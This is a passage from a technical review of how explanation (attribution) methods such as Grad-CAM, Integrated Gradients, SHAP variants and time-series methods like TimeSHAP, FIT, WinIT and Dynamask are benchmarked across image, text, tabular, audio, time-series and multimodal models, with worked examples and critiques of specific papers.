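| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Local filters and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
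| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| *Random map* | | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's peak hit the box less often than a random point would.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for much of the low correlation. Without them, the mean correlation recalculated from the published scores is about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the pair that had looked least alike, is 0.87. The other nine methods that run on every network therefore mostly kept their order. Keeping Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ but leaving out the two EfficientViT networks gives a mean of about 0.63.

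A method can keep its rank and still perform much worse on a different architecture. Integrated Gradients scored 0.92 on ResNet-50 but 0.64 on ViT-B/16, barely better than a random point. The two attention methods could not run on six of the seven transformers. One needs a special position that gathers information for the final classification, which only ViT-B/16 has. The other has rules only for standard attention.

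### Measured causes and hypotheses

Grad-CAM treats each cell of the final feature map as a description of the matching part of the image. EfficientViT and Swin-B both have a 7-by-7 final map, so low resolution cannot explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues found that, across 20 images, signal strength varied much less between cells on EfficientViT than on Swin-B (coefficients of variation of 0.29 and 0.56). They attribute this flatter map to linear attention, which lets every cell draw on the whole image, and conclude that linear attention moves Grad-CAM's peak off the object.

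The flatness was measured, but its cause and its effect on Grad-CAM are inferred. ViT-B/16 also lets every patch draw on the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there, so this access alone can't be the explanation. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of architecture and size.

Grad-CAM++ fails for a different reason. It weights each cell of a feature map $A$ by a ratio of higher derivatives of the class score $Y$ with respect to that cell:

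$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{Y''_{ij}}{2Y''_{ij}+\big(\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}\big)Y'''_{ij}}$$

A Grad-CAM++ weight becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens when attention connects all patches at once, because many positive and negative terms can then cancel. If so, Grad-CAM++ should be unstable on ViT-B/16 and behave normally on Swin-B, where attention stays within small windows. The Max-Sensitivity scores fit this: on ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.2 and Grad-CAM 1.9, while on Swin-B they scored 0.206 and 0.204. When the team repeated the test on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of them on MaxViT-S, which also mixes information globally.

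This evidence for the mechanism is good but indirect, since they report the instability and not the denominators. The repeat also used different software, which changed Grad-CAM's score on ViT-B/16 from 1.94 to 0.27. The pattern stayed the same, but the exact numbers depend on the implementation.

VarGrad was unstable on Swin-B, where its Max-Sensitivity was 73.5, compared with 0.86 on PVT-v2. The paper's hypothesis is that noise may push information across the hard edges of Swin-B's windows and make the gradient jump. A handful of images with extreme values also dominate the average, which comes from a single random seed.

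### When the metric changes the verdict

Grad-CAM scores almost perfectly on several transformers when its peak only has to fall inside a box. This test is easy to pass because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average and most objects are near the centre. With exact outlines, Grad-CAM's three scores of 1.00 drop to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures. Nishankar and colleagues consider the outline measure more reliable, but they computed it for only six of the thirteen methods and based the 0.35 on the boxes.

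Their main faithfulness test could not separate the methods. *Faithfulness correlation* blanks out random sets of input values and checks whether sets with higher total scores cause larger falls in the output. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while results for individual images typically varied by 0.22 to 0.25. A statistical test for differences between the methods gave p = 0.57, so the data are compatible with no difference.

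A larger test might still find differences in faithfulness between the methods, because each trial blanked only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, and each image had only 20 trials. A related measure, the faithfulness estimate, gave p = 0.011, which rose to 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics. The benchmark shows that localisation rankings change between architectures and that robustness can collapse, but it does not establish whether faithfulness rankings change too.

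A trait that improves a method's score on one property can also worsen its score on another. Attention Rollout had the best robustness score on ViT-B/16 (0.090) because its maps were almost flat, but their peaks fell inside the box only 64% of the time. More computation did not reliably improve localisation. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds, but Occlusion localised better on only two of the eight networks, the EfficientViTs.

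### LATEC: images, volumes and point clouds

An earlier benchmark, LATEC, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs and other two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. For each data type, they used three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer. They found that rankings "typically generalize well over datasets and model architectures". Faithfulness rankings correlated positively between all architectures, though less strongly for point clouds.

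Rankings did not carry over between data types. This table gives the average faithfulness rank (1 is best) of four methods on the networks without attention.

| Method | Images (14 methods) | Volumes (14 methods) | Point clouds (11 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 14 | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| LIME | 14 | 9.5 | 2.5 |

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, as a starting point because it did well overall on faithfulness and robustness. Yet it came last for faithfulness on these point-cloud networks, while LIME rose from last to near the top. LIME's results need some caution, because the benchmark used only ten altered inputs per explanation, whereas LIME's inventors used thousands. Ten is very few for an image divided into 16-by-16-pixel blocks, and even less adequate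 for 1,024 separate points.

The metrics also disagreed. For four of the methods, including Occlusion, the ranks from different metrics were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases. Occlusion, which covers whole regions, ranked 3rd of 17 on a faithfulness metric that also removes regions and 16th on one that removes small groups of pixels. Covert and colleagues found the same bias with handwritten digits.

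### Do the two benchmarks conflict?

Nishankar and colleagues don't discuss LATEC, but their results are largely compatible with LATEC's. The correlation of 0.35 is for localisation, which LATEC excluded. LATEC found agreement between architectures on faithfulness, which the 2026 benchmark could not measure well enough to rank methods.

The choice of networks also matters. LATEC's only transformer for flat images was DeiT, a plain design similar to ViT-B/16, so LATEC could not have detected a failure specific to linear attention. Where the two studies overlap, their results for Grad-CAM agree. Klein and colleagues name the Grad-CAM family as one of two exceptions to their finding, and Grad-CAM's faithfulness rank on images fell from 3 on convolutional networks to 9.5 on the transformer. The other exception was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through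 the network and needed different rules for transformers.

Aggregation explains some of the remaining difference. LATEC's main rankings combine scores from many datasets and networks, then average ranks over up to 11 faithfulness metrics. This reduces the influence of quirks in individual tests, but those quirks may affect a developer with one model and one dataset. A correlation of 0.35 would also count as "positive" agreement in LATEC, which is a modest standard.

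Some rankings change even when every network is convolutional. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark with eight methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets. They removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. The correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of the nine between removal orders.

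A threshold of 0.8 is demanding, and the figure of 0.60 for Nishankar and colleagues' data without the Grad-CAM methods would fall below it too. But the changes in ranking are unlikely to be just noise, because rankings stayed almost the same when Duan and colleagues tested one network at different stages of its training. They combined all their results into a leaderboard with Input×Gradient first and Integrated Gradients second. This list may be a sensible place to start, but the individual rankings varied too much for it to replace a test on the model in use. Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on one image dataset don't always hold on another, and they recommend a separate benchmark for each use case.

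### Text, tables and audio

For text, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared two ways of scoring words, by attention weights and by gradients, on seven language models and four tasks. They kept the top-scoring 20% of each text, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived:

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(x_{\text{kept}})-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction and $\varnothing$ is an empty text. Suppose the score is 0.78 for a full film review, 0.50 for an empty one and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. Those two words preserve 79% of the signal. To judge whether 79% is high, Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with 50 random selections of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random selections that the explanation beats.

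With deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The ranking therefore carried over well, but it depended on how the test removed words. Basu and Chakraborty also replaced the unwanted words with words from other texts. For Llama-3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this cut attention's win rate from 86% to 43%. The win rate for gradients barely changed, from about 84% to 83%, so the ranking reversed.

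In 18 of 56 deletion tests, the explanation did worse than randomly chosen words. Most of these involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. A benchmark that reports only a ranking would not show this, because a ranking always puts some method first, even if all of them are bad.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers software that tests eight attribution methods on text models for faithfulness, complexity and plausibility (how reasonable an explanation seems to people). Plausibility is a poor substitute for faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty found virtually no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important.

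Text metrics can be biased towards certain methods too. Some keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this favours methods with higher average scores, because they keep more of the text. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. Such biases become more serious when researchers train an explainer to do well on faithfulness metrics, as *DeepFaith* (2025) does for images, text and tables.

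In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one column at a time on 32 tabular datasets. They left out localisation because a table has no regions to point at. To run one of the faithfulness tests in standard software, they had to convert each row into image format. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its columns, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

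Audio has far fewer numerical comparisons. Researchers often turn a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and apply image methods to it. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual machine sounds, reports that most studies then judge the heatmaps by eye, although different methods often highlight different regions for the same model. The paper instead disturbs frequency bands to test whether the model relies on them.

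Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, instead used the times at which target sounds occur as a stand-in for the correct explanation. Some model-agnostic methods scored close to perfect after tuning. Like the Pointing Game, this test assumes that the model relies on the target sound. Bolaños and colleagues also used the explanations to uncover spurious correlations. If a model relies on some accompanying noise instead, their benchmark would count a correct explanation as an error.

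## Why do importance scores mislead on time series?

An attribution for the two years of account transactions that the bank added to its loan model would score each variable at each moment, such as the balance on 3 March. Neighbouring values resemble each other (*autocorrelation*). The balance on 3 March is usually close to the balance on 2 March, so hiding one of them removes little information. Effects can also be delayed. A payday loan taken out in March may raise the predicted risk only in May, when the repayment is due. If the model makes a new prediction every day, the same balance may matter a lot to one prediction and little to the next.

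The meaning of a series may also lie in its shape. Shuffling the readings within one heartbeat keeps every value but destroys its shape. In *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, Schlegel, Keim and colleagues (2020) point out that changing single time points cannot show whether a model has learned such patterns. They therefore plan a benchmark that also reorders whole intervals or replaces them with their mean.

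### Fourteen methods in intensive care

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) studies a model that predicts every five minutes whether an intensive-care patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. The model takes 231 clinical variables as input, and a week-long stay has 2,016 time steps. A mask inside the model stops each prediction from using later observations.

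Most of the 14 explanation methods that Yadav and Subbian applied return a map of 231 × 2,016 scores for every prediction. One patient's week therefore produces about 939 million scores, and there is no agreed way to combine them. In the two patients they examined, the maps changed sharply between two consecutive steps during circulatory failure, five minutes apart. Gradient and SHAP-based methods gave the highest scores to the current step and almost none to earlier ones, which hid any contribution from the hours before the failure. Methods that remove or shuffle inputs often gave scores to observations made after the prediction.

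If the mask works, those later scores are wrong, because a measurement taken at 10:05 cannot change what the model predicted at 10:00. The study does not identify the cause, which could be the software, the way it combines outputs or the mask itself.

The near-empty maps are harder to judge because the model may in fact rely on the latest measurements, especially for a patient whose circulation has already failed. Sharp changes between maps may also be accurate. Yadav and Subbian expected smooth maps because a patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes, but a model's behaviour can change more sharply than the patient's condition.

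### Four methods built for sequences

**TimeSHAP** extends Kernel SHAP to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one event at a time and carry a memory of it forward. If Kernel SHAP changes only the latest event, the memory still holds the rest of the history, and earlier events get no credit. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, changed the whole sequence instead. They arranged it as a grid $X$ with one row per feature and one column per event, and filled a second grid $B$ with each feature's average. TimeSHAP removes a feature by replacing its row with averages, and an event by replacing its column:

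$$h^{\text{feature}}(z)=D_zX+(I-D_z)B,\qquad h^{\text{event}}(z)=XD_z+B(I-D_z)$$

Here $z$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which rows or columns remain, and $D_z$ is the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal.

Each extra event doubles the number of combinations, so TimeSHAP first merges old events. It moves a dividing line back from the latest event until the joint score of all older events falls below a threshold, then treats those events as one. Bento and colleagues tested this on a model that detects bank account takeovers. For sequences the model flagged, they could merge all but the most recent 10% of events. The latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average, so explaining that event alone would have missed more than half of the score. TimeSHAP also gave high scores to the client's age, and an audit then confirmed that the model raised more false alarms about older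 clients.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP for models with an output at every step. The adapted version explains each output using only the steps up to that time, so later observations cannot receive a score.

**FIT**, short for Feature Importance in Time, measures how much of a change in the prediction a new observation accounts for. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, defined the score of a set of observations $S$ at time $t$ as

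$$I(x_S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death jumps from 10% to 60% when new readings arrive, a divergence of 0.75. With only the new heart rate, the model would have predicted 50%, a divergence of 0.02 from the full prediction, so heart rate scores 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73. If the new blood pressure alone would have left the risk at 10%, blood pressure scores zero. To calculate these partial predictions, FIT fills in the other new readings with plausible values from a generator trained on the data.

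FIT covers only immediate effects. **WinIT** (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) was an attempt to capture delayed ones. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, start from $i(S)_a^b$, the change in the prediction at time $b$ when feature $S$ is unknown from time $a$ to time $b$. The importance of the single observation at time $a$ is then a difference:

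$$I(S,a,b)=i(S)_a^b-i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Suppose hiding the balance from March to May changes May's prediction by 0.6, and hiding it only in April and May changes the prediction by 0.1. March's balance then gets a score of 0.5, the difference between the two. WinIT averages such scores over a window of later predictions.

Leung and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which a spike changes the correct label only after a delay. On a scale where 1 means the scores pick out exactly the right observations, WinIT reached 0.996 and FIT 0.002. DeepLIFT, a general-purpose method that passes scores backwards through the network, reached 0.883, so a specialised method was not essential.

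**Dynamask** learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature at each time, and uses these values as importance scores (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021, *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*). Where the mask is low, Dynamask replaces the observation with a smoothed version of its neighbours. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024), for example, uses an average of the feature's earlier values. Dynamask trains the mask to keep few observations while preserving the prediction, and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring time steps (*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, 2026).

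This replacement doesn't work on values that stay constant. If a patient's blood pressure is always dangerously high, its moving average is equally high, so the replacement removes nothing. The penalty also affects how to interpret the intensive-care study, in which Yadav and Subbian favoured Dynamask and a related method, ExtremalMask, partly because their maps were smoother. A method trained to produce smooth maps will do so even if the model's reliance on its inputs doesn't change smoothly.

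### The 2026 case against flat scores

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that most existing methods are unsuited to time series in principle. It calls an attribution *flat* if it scores each variable at each time without accounting for other inputs that may carry that variable's effect. In an autocorrelated series, an early value may matter only because it influences a later value that the model uses. The paper argues that flat scores cannot distinguish this indirect influence from a direct one.

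It tests this with three small models that forecast the next value of a series from the two before it, $x_1$ and then $x_2$:

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_2=\beta x_2+\gamma x_1,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the data follow $x_2=\delta x_1+\text{noise}$. Of these two, only $f_2$ uses $x_1$ directly. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. The bracketed term in $f_3$ is therefore always zero, and $f_3$ makes the same predictions as $f_1$ on all real data.

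The paper sets two rules for a good explanation. *On-manifold evaluation* requires identical scores for models that agree on all inputs that can occur. *Conditional separation* requires a score of zero for an input that is independent of the output once the other inputs are known. According to the paper, $x_1$ should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$, and above zero under $f_2$.

| Method | $x_1$ under $f_1$ (target: 0) | $x_1$ under $f_2$ (target: above 0) | $x_1$ under $f_3$ (target: 0) |
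|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime, another version of SHAP | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE, a version of LIME | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's. Kernel SHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods all separated direct from mediated influence, giving $x_1$ no importance under $f_1$ and a clear score under $f_2$. They failed only on $f_3$, where the models differ only on inputs that never occur. This is the off-manifold problem, which also affects photographs and tables.

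The paper's theorem about SHAP conflicts with its own table. The proof uses a model like $f_1$ and asserts that every version of SHAP gives $x_1$ a nonzero score because of the autocorrelation. That is true of conditional Shapley values, which fill gaps with values that fit the remaining inputs. Kernel SHAP ignores those correlations, and it scored 0.00. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula for its rule on a linear model:

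$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the input's coefficient and $\mu_i$ is its average. An input with a coefficient of zero gets a score of zero, even if it correlates strongly with other inputs.

The paper considers FIT, WinIT and Dynamask the most promising starting points because they replace missing values with more realistic ones. But FIT and WinIT returned zero every time, and any method that does so passes the tests on $f_1$ and $f_3$. Dynamask passed all three tests by the paper's marking, but only because a score of 0.01 counted as detecting $x_1$ under $f_2$.

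The paper proposes replacing flat scores with a *transition tensor*, which has an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time. This could show which variable influences which forecast. The toy models have only one variable, so their tensor contains one number per time step, the same as a flat map, and they cannot show that the new format helps. The paper leaves open how to build a working method that obeys both rules.

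### Two models that always agree

When $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the models $f_1=x_2$ and $f_3=1.5x_2-0.5x_1$ both return 2 for the input (2, 2). With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies each value by its coefficient, which gives (0, 2) for $f_1$ and (−1, 3) for $f_3$. Every point on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) is a realistic input, but the derivatives are off-manifold because each describes a change in one value while the other stays fixed.

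If both values average zero, three approaches give these scores for $(x_1,x_2)$:

| Approach | $f_1$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or Kernel SHAP | (0, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Conditional separation, as worded | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Conditional separation gives $x_1$ a score of zero because $x_1$ adds no information once $x_2$ is known. But $x_2$ also adds no information once $x_1$ is known, so the rule gives zero to $x_2$ too, even though it is the only input that $f_1$ uses. No input is then credited for an output of 2. The paper draws an arrow from $x_2$ to the forecast in this scenario, which contradicts its own definition of an arrow.

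The verdict on $f_3$ also holds only if there is no noise. Even slight Gaussian noise between the two values makes every pair of values possible, so $f_1$ and $f_3$ no longer always agree. Conditional separation then allows $x_1$ to have a nonzero score under $f_3$, and the −1 is no longer a violation. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise. The paper's concern still matters in practice, because when two inputs are almost identical, the training data provide little information about how a model should behave when they differ. The split between −1 and 3 may then depend largely on chance during training.

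### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither kind of Shapley value is right in general. Kernel SHAP's rule is *true to the model* because it credits only the inputs the function uses, while the conditional rule is *true to the data* because it spreads credit among correlated inputs. They tested both rules on two tasks.

One model predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set them to their averages one by one in that order to see how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model. Applicants want to know what would lower their predicted risk, but the test favours this ranking because the test and the method behind the ranking both change inputs without regard to their correlations.

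The other task was to find the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. The ranking that was true to the data found more of these genes. A researcher doing this cares about the biology, not which of several correlated genes one model happened to use. But Chen and colleagues got similar results by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and explaining it with the other rule. That took seconds, while the conditional rule took six hours to calculate.

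Researchers still disagree about which rule should be the default. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the rule that is true to the model for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management, because the other rule tests the model on cases that never arise and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a similar dispute over whether an input that the function ignores should get any credit for indirect influence.

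*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves on inputs that have never occurred. Suppose a fault wipes out the earlier reading in the example above, and the software records it as 0. The model $f_1$ still returns 2, but $f_3$ now returns 3. An engineer could have foreseen this difference from the scores (0, 2) and (−1, 3), but not from (1, 1) and (1, 1).

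One can also report both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting a score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependencies between features. Under $f_3$, the conditional score of 1 for $x_1$ would split into −1 from the function and +2 from the dependency between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### How the methods compare in tests

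Methods borrowed from other data types did fairly well in an early benchmark. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) applied 12 methods to six time-series datasets and found that most could identify the important values. On one set of heartbeat recordings, keeping the highest-scoring 6% to 32% of values, depending on the method, was enough to preserve 90% of the predictions. No method was best on every measure. Methods that remove inputs tended to give smoother and more stable maps, while gradient methods were faster. Dynamask was the most stable but often ranked values poorly.

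Mercier and colleagues used a single convolutional network and 100 test samples from each dataset. The network gave one label to each complete series, so the problems that Yadav and Subbian found with models that produce an output at every time step could not arise.

Tests that remove values are also difficult to design for time series, because neighbouring values reveal much of what is missing. One solution is to hide all later values of the same feature too, but this removes more data when a method picks an early time point, which unfairly favours methods that pick early points. Leung and colleagues tried several ways of hiding values and found that the choice could lead to very different conclusions about which method was best.

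A more recent comparison reversed the apparent progress of specialised methods. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, noticed that standard tests remove all the important values at once. If one value raises the predicted risk and another lowers it, removing both may change nothing, even though each matters. Their alternative, Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD), removes the values one at a time and adds up the changes:

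$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\|_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ most important values. The table shows results for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. ContraLSP is another method that learns masks.

| Method | Accuracy after removing 20% at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
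| ExtremalMask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| WinIT | 0.989 | 0.020 |
| FIT | 0.991 | 0.015 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP scored best of these methods on the standard test but worst on CPD. Integrated Gradients, which has no special handling of time, beat every specialised method on CPD except the researchers' own.

TIMING modifies Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of zero, the original method shrinks the whole series at once, so a heartbeat at half its height still has the same shape. TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches at their original values while the rest grows from zero, so it also covers inputs in which the pattern is broken. However, it loses completeness, meaning that its scores need not add up to the change in output.

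Jang and colleagues designed both the measure and the winning method, and replacing removed values with zeros suits a method with a zero baseline. These facts do not fully explain the results, because Integrated Gradients also beat ExtremalMask and ContraLSP on all six real datasets when averages replaced the removed values. On one of the two simulated datasets, however, ExtremalMask and ContraLSP were better at identifying the values that determined the correct answer, though ExtremalMask found hardly any of them on the other. Jang and colleagues reply that a trained model may not rely on those values.

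Integrated Gradients also has some support in forecasting. *NVExplain* (2026) introduces a method that tracks a model's internal states, and reports that 67.1% of its attributions passed a faithfulness test on the ILI dataset. Integrated Gradients scored 76.1%, but took far more computation. On a weather dataset, the new method's maps were much smoother than TimeSHAP's. The paper interprets the smoothness as a sign of readability, which is a safer reading than faithfulness.

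## What do separate image and text explanations miss?

Suppose the bank builds two models to flag forged loan applications using a scanned payslip and the applicant's letter. Both models respond to one cue in the image, such as mismatched fonts, and one in the text, such as an implausible salary. The joint model outputs 1 only when both cues are present, while the additive model adds 0.5 for each cue. For an application with both cues, both models output 1, and their Shapley values are the same, with 0.5 each for the image and the text.

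The interaction tells the two models apart. If $v$ is the output when only the named cues are present, the interaction is

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{image})-v(\text{text})+v(\text{neither})$$

The interaction is 1 for the joint model and 0 for the additive one. A model that outputs 1 when it finds either cue also gets scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but its interaction is −1 because the cues duplicate each other.

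| | Joint model | Additive model | Either-cue model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (image, text) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output if only the text cue remains | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The difference matters to an applicant who can prove the payslip is genuine. That proof would clear the applicant under the joint model, halve the score under the additive model and change nothing under the either-cue model.

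### The case against separate explanations

Explanations of models that take both images and text often show a heatmap for the image next to highlighted words for the text. Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that researchers should stop relying on this practice because it hides how the modalities influence each other.

Agarwal's main example is a hypothetical model that uses a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes to diagnose pneumonia. The heatmap highlights the lungs, and the text explanation highlights phrases such as "common cold". Both explanations look medically sensible, but the model may have relied on the notes alone.

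In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from a large set of questions about chest X-rays and trained a small text-only language model on what remained. On held-out questions, the model outperformed every image-reading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions therefore contains enough clues for a model to succeed without seeing an X-ray. This makes Agarwal's shortcut plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular image-reading model uses it.

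Agarwal also objects to explanations based on attention weights. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) found that these were the most common explanations for attention-based models in the studies from 2020 to early 2024 that they reviewed in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*. Agarwal argues that attention shows where a model routes information, not whether that information changed the answer. In support of this, other researchers have altered a language model's attention weights without changing its predictions. Attention is still useful, and it usually beat gradients in Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on text. But a map of attention to both inputs can hide the fact that one of them decided the answer.

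Agarwal proposes three requirements for a better explanation. The first, **modality influence**, compares the model's output $f(x)$ with its output $f(x_{-m})$ after a neutral stand-in, such as a blank image, has replaced modality $m$. If the output changes by $\Delta f_m$, the explanation for that modality must change by at least a related amount:

$$\Delta E_m\ \ge\ \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m$$

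The formula is too weak because it only requires that some constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge 0$ exist. If the output is a probability, $\Delta f_m$ is at most 1, so setting both constants to 1 lets every explanation pass. The formula also sets no upper limit on how much the explanation may change. When the X-ray doesn't affect the model's output, $\Delta f_m$ is zero and the heatmap may still change by any amount, although Agarwal writes that it should stay the same.

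**Synergistic faithfulness** has two tests for each modality. Keeping only the highlighted parts should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing them should change it substantially. Both tests leave the other modalities intact. Suppose an explanation correctly highlights both forgery cues. Removing one cue lowers the output by 1 in the joint model and by 0.5 in the additive model. With a threshold of 0.4, the explanation passes for both models, so the tests do not detect the interaction. The same explanation fails for the either-cue model because the remaining cue is enough. No explanation could pass for a model that does not use X-rays, because removing parts of the image never changes its output. The requirement therefore partly tests the model instead of the explanation.

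**Unified stability** requires that a small change to one modality cause only a small change in the explanation of that modality and of every other. Agarwal supports this requirement with a single photograph of a dog. Altering the photograph slightly left the model's caption the same but reordered the concepts that supposedly explained the caption, ranking "memes" above "puppy". One photograph can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. As with the smooth maps for intensive care, stability is desirable only where the model itself behaves smoothly.

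### Are the explanations really separate?

Agarwal describes existing methods as explaining each modality in isolation, and defines the explanation for modality $m$ as a function of that modality's data and the model. But in the stability formulas, the explanation is a function of all the inputs, which is closer to how most attribution methods work. The gradient for an image, $\partial f(x_I,x_T)/\partial x_I$, also depends on the text $x_T$. For the model $f=x_Ix_T$, this gradient is $x_T$, so a different text gives a different image score. A Grad-CAM map for a model that answers questions about pictures can also change with the question.

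If the pneumonia model ignored the X-ray, the gradient for every pixel would be zero, and Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value would also give the image a score of zero. A heatmap could still appear over the lungs if the software stretched each map to its own full colour range, which makes negligible scores look large. Putting the image and text scores on one scale would show that the model relied on the text, without requiring a new method.

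A shared scale would not reveal interactions. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) both for the product $x_Ix_T$ and for the average $(x_I+x_T)/2$. The two can be distinguished by explaining the image again with the text at its baseline, where the image score drops to 0 for the product but stays at ½ for the average. Agarwal's abstract similarly proposes measuring how removing one modality changes the explanation of another, but the paper's formula compares explanations of the same modality. Each separate map therefore takes the other input into account but doesn't show how the map would change if that input were different.

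### Text and image shares

Some researchers have asked a simpler question: how much does each modality contribute overall? In early work, two groups measured how performance changed when they removed or swapped a modality, but one found that models relied more on text and the other found that they relied more on images.

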